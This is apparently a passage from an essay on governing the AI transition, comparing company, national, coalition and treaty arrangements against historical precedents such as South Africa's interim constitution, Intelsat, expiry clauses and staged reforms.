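Richard Arneson takes the opposite side in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He argues that voting gives people power over others, and that nobody has a right to such power unless the arrangement produces better results than the alternatives. On this view, the company does nothing wrong if its charter is the best available and no other route would have better consequences. That condition would be hard to meet, because a company that asks nobody loses one of the main ways of finding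 out that it is wrong.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests that some objections to the route are really about the destination. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. People who lived well only because a benevolent company or AI allowed it would be unfree in the same way, so their society would not be a wholly good end state. If the company later gave them the power to amend the charter and remove its authors, the only remaining objection would be that they were originally excluded.

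In Forethought's footnotes, MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society. Someone could therefore hold that a future that began with a dictator's seizure of power is not near-best, however benevolent the dictator. MacAskill's definition of viatopia allows this view but does not require it.

People who accept the third claim still have to decide how much weight to give it. If the convention took five years and the company's charter would have saved everyone who died in the meantime, waiting for consent would lead to about 310 million preventable deaths. Some of those people would have had good reason to object to the wait, and a majority vote for it would not amount to their consent, so neither route has everyone's agreement.

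The company might hope that people will approve of its charter later. That approval has some value, especially if people are free to criticise and replace the charter. But it justifies much less if the company's AI has shaped their beliefs, or if the company has designed the minds whose approval it seeks.

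## Which ways of organising the AI transition does the record favour?

For the AI transition, history gives some support to sharing control among parties who can stop one another, and to making early rules temporary. Both safeguards fail if one party becomes strong enough to ignore them. History doesn't show which way of organising the transition would be best, because the closest precedents are few and mostly involve less powerful technology.

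The debate is mostly about four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who has no vote | Speed | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Company leaders, within national laws | The public, except through those laws | Fast, and hard to slow down | New laws or a government takeover |
| One state's project | That state's government | Other countries | Slow to set up, then able to race or pause | The legislature withdraws money or authority |
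| A coalition of states | Member governments, usually by weighted vote | Non-members | Perhaps years to negotiate | Members renegotiate, leave or shut it down |
| An agreement between rivals | Each government, within shared limits | Smaller countries | Slowest to agree, and meant to restrain | Either side withdraws or cheats |

### Competing companies or a national project

The main reason to leave AI to competing companies is that it keeps power dispersed. As Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out, rival companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct. They also have a strong incentive to sell their best systems, which a monopolist might keep for itself. But competition can make companies neglect safety, and customers may not correct this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that customers may demand more safety or less, depending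 on how the companies try to make money.

Governments can change this arrangement fairly easily while they have far more coercive power than any company, but they need to know what the companies are doing. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) warns that governments risk depending on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He wants many independent centres of expertise connected by common standards, as the bodies that coordinate the internet are.

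The strongest argument for a national project is that it could protect AI labs from espionage. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They argue that companies racing each other won't accept the cost and delay of proper security, and that it can't be added at the last minute because secure data centres take years to build. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no one person could use superintelligence unchecked.

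A single project might be easier to secure because it has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Forethought doubts that these advantages are decisive. A single project would attract more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. The government could also impose strict security on several companies.

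The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent. It was secret and under military control, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949. A state project need not be so secretive. Lawfare contrasts the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon programme, which cost a similar share of national income, about 0.4 per cent a year.

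A national project would also remove the domestic rivals that might restrain it. The remaining checks on it would be government policies, which the government could change. Mainly for this reason, Forethought guessed, with little confidence, that centralising would do more harm than good.

### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill's main argument for a coalition is that one democracy might turn authoritarian during the transition, but several are unlikely to do so together. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he says that even five countries would provide meaningful resistance. The members would also write the AI's rules together, and each would want to ensure the AI wouldn't help anyone stage a coup in a member country.

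If each of five countries had an independent 20 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be only 0.03 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because the same crisis could affect them all. But the chance that at least one turned authoritarian would be 67 per cent if the risks were independent, and the others might not be able to restrain it if it was the strongest.

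The voting rules in MacAskill's proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), show how hard this is to prevent. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Countries that comply with the project's limits would share 10 per cent, and the last 23 per cent would be for sale to later members, including companies, which would get no votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the vote.

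If companies bought all of that 23 per cent and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make even major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty leaves that condition out.

The physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut them down with kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a stolen part alone.

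Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows why junior partners might want such safeguards. Britain joined its research to the American project in 1943, and the following year Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep collaborating after the war. Congress ended most of the sharing in 1946, and the British had to build their own bomb.

MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world, but thinks a broader group may be unfeasible. He is also unsure whether a coalition would be better than well-regulated companies, because it could be bureaucratic and concentrate power.

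Existing alliances are much looser. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. It set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments objected to vague definitions and feared losing control of their own regulations.

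Smaller powers could bargain better as a group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some choice over the technology they use. MacAskill similarly wants democracies other than the United States to form a bloc before they negotiate with it.

### An agreement between rivals

A coalition that left out China could intensify the race with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide agreement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, rival governments share an interest in stopping it and should put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. Governments that doubt the danger have less reason to agree.

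Arms control shows that rivals can restrain themselves when they can check on each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. These cases support an AI agreement only by analogy, because missiles are much easier to count than copies of a computer program.

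More than 30 countries, most of them European, signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Komaitis reports that it proposes exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only after a crisis. Governments would then write those rules in a hurry, which is a good reason to make them temporary.

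### How South Africa bound its constitution-makers

South Africa's negotiators disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The African National Congress (ANC) wanted an elected assembly, which it expected to dominate. The National Party, which had created apartheid, wanted guarantees before it gave up power. The interim constitution of 1993 gave the ANC its assembly but limited what that assembly could do.

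The two houses of parliament elected in 1994 sat together as a constitutional assembly of 490 members. Adopting a text took a two-thirds majority, or 327 votes. The ANC had 312 seats, so it needed help from other parties. If the assembly could not reach two-thirds, a simple majority could send a text to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent. The ANC had won almost 63 per cent in 1994, so its opponents might have been able to delay it but not stop it.

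The 34 principles agreed in advance bound the ANC more firmly. The Constitutional Court had to certify that the text met all of them, even if the text went to a referendum, and the assembly could not amend the principles or skip certification. The court rejected the first text in 1996, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had.

The interim constitution also required the winners to share power. Any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of cabinet posts, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 seats, so F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, became a deputy to Nelson Mandela. The Communist leader Joe Slovo had proposed such temporary power-sharing in 1992, along with protection for existing officials' jobs and pensions, to make the old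 regime less likely to resist.

One of South Africa's 34 constitutional principles required power-sharing until 30 April 1999. The National Party left the government in 1996, but the Inkatha Freedom Party stayed and the government survived. The requirement expired on schedule. The elite pacts in Chile and Venezuela did lasting harm partly because their main concessions had no end date.

Other countries have had less success with interim arrangements. Nepal's interim constitution of 2007 gave an elected assembly two years to write a permanent one. The assembly repeatedly extended its own deadline and dissolved in 2012 without finishing, and a second assembly adopted a constitution only in 2015. In Sudan, generals and civilians agreed in 2019 to share power until elections, with a civilian due to take over as chair of the ruling council partway through. The army seized power in October 2021,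 shortly before that handover was expected.

The historical support for interim constitutions is weak, although South Africa shows how one can work. An interim constitution lets a country act sooner but leaves the final rules uncertain. South Africa had a court whose rulings the ANC accepted, but no court has comparable authority over the leading AI powers.

### Would Intelsat work for AI?

Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim rules for a new technology. The United States and its allies signed the first agreements in 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a global system (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Intelsat launched a satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

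Members invested money and received satellite service, a share of the profits and access to the technology. Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. For important decisions, it still needed allies with another 12.5 per cent. On some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

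The Europeans accepted the interim terms because they could not yet build a rival system and the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The negotiators had aimed to finish by 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until the new ones were ready, so the delay favoured the United States.

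MacAskill's draft treaty copies the promise to renegotiate. Members would agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. He doesn't say what would happen if they missed the deadline. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a good reason to wait, since people could design better institutions with more thought and advanced AI to help them. But it also argues that the first AGI project might become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government.

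That possibility weakens the comparison with Intelsat. In 1964 the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, which would strengthen the allies' position before the final negotiations. If AI speeds up its own development, the American lead might grow instead, and the other members would have less power to enforce the promise when the deadline arrived. An earlier deadline, before AGI, would protect them better.

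Intelsat's success therefore supports an AI coalition only by analogy. Even Intelsat's fast start took two years, which may be too slow if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Sharing the technology could also make it less secure. A reader of the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with many member countries might be unable to stop its AI from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

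### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause makes a law lapse, rather than stay in force, when politicians can't agree on its future. In the United States Senate, opponents of an ordinary law usually need 60 of the 100 votes to advance a repeal bill, but 41 senators can usually block the renewal of a law that is due to expire.

Some temporary laws end on schedule. The American ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Emergency powers often last past their original expiry dates. After bombings in Birmingham in 1974, Britain passed an anti-terrorism act that was due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. The United States set sixteen surveillance provisions of its 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

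An expiry clause offers no protection if the government controls whoever votes on renewal. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in 1937. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and the parliament they controlled renewed the Act.

The evidence that expiry clauses restrain governments is weak, since there are prominent examples on both sides. The clauses cause little delay and may help negotiators agree sooner, because doubters know they will get another vote. But they could weaken security if a useful safeguard lapses at a dangerous time or a rival waits for it to end.

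An expiry date that suits an ordinary law may also be too distant for AI. Within five years, the government might have automated the work of the police and officials who could have refused to enforce an expired power. It would be safer to require a new vote before each step in that automation, as well as on a fixed date.

### Guarantees and compensation

People who expect to lose from a change may accept it if they keep something valuable. The best evidence is Brancati and Snyder's finding that power-sharing makes early elections after civil wars less dangerous, at least at first. This supports short-term guarantees fairly strongly, at least where the losers could otherwise go back to war.

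The evidence on paying losers is weaker. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The enslaved people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several more years. The payment helped the law pass without a war, but Britain's slaveholders were much less powerful than those of the American South, who controlled state governments and could raise an army.

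Japan's experience in the 1870s suggests that the terms offered to people who lose power or income matter. The new government gave the feudal lords generous incomes when it abolished their domains, and they mostly gave up power peacefully. It later replaced the stipends of the samurai, the warrior class, with bonds that paid much less, and thousands joined a rebellion in 1877. The samurai had other grievances, including a ban on wearing swords.

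With AI, the potential losers include the owners of AI companies and the people whose work AI replaces. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American government to nationalise the companies and give their owners almost nothing. This would save the government an enormous sum, but owners who expected it would have a strong reason to resist or move their assets abroad. Compensating them would weaken that incentive, but it would also reward people who had taken risks with everyone else's future.

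A coalition could make itself more secure by compensating other countries, which would then have less reason to steal its models or race against it. MacAskill reserves equity for compliant countries and would split half of it equally among them and half in proportion to population. If every country took part, India would get a little under 1 per cent of the project. A country with no vote could not enforce the promise of equity once the project became dominant, so payments would be worth more if they began early.

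### Changing in stages

Stockholm tested a charge for driving into the city from January to July 2006, then suspended it before a referendum. Traffic fell by about a fifth during the trial and mostly returned when the charge ended. A narrow majority voted to bring it back, and it became permanent in 2007. Voters could compare life with and without the charge, and the city had shown that it could end the charge after introducing it.

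China also introduced its market reforms in stages, on a larger scale. From 1980 the government let Shenzhen and a few other places experiment with foreign investment before it extended similar policies to more of the country. These experiments probably helped officials learn, but China's growth had many causes. The historical support for staged change is therefore weak, and it applies to AI mostly by analogy. The analogy is limited because a country or company that pauses AI development might fear that a rival will overtake it, while a city that suspends a road charge has no such worry.

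*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies staging to a national AI project without endorsing such a project. At each checkpoint, developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and Congress would give a board of experts legal power to reject new training runs. Staff would have to report dangerous abilities well before they reached the level that required a pause.

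More frequent checks catch problems sooner but take more time. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework scheduled tests each time the effective computing power behind its models doubled, while Anthropic's scheduled them at every fourfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests and Anthropic three. If each round stopped work for a month, OpenAI's schedule would add three more months of delay than Anthropic's, which could matter if a rival was close behind.

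A way back also has to work in practice. A government agency could test one by running its services without AI for a week each year. This would make the agency less efficient, but it would reveal any dependence on AI while there was still time to reduce it.
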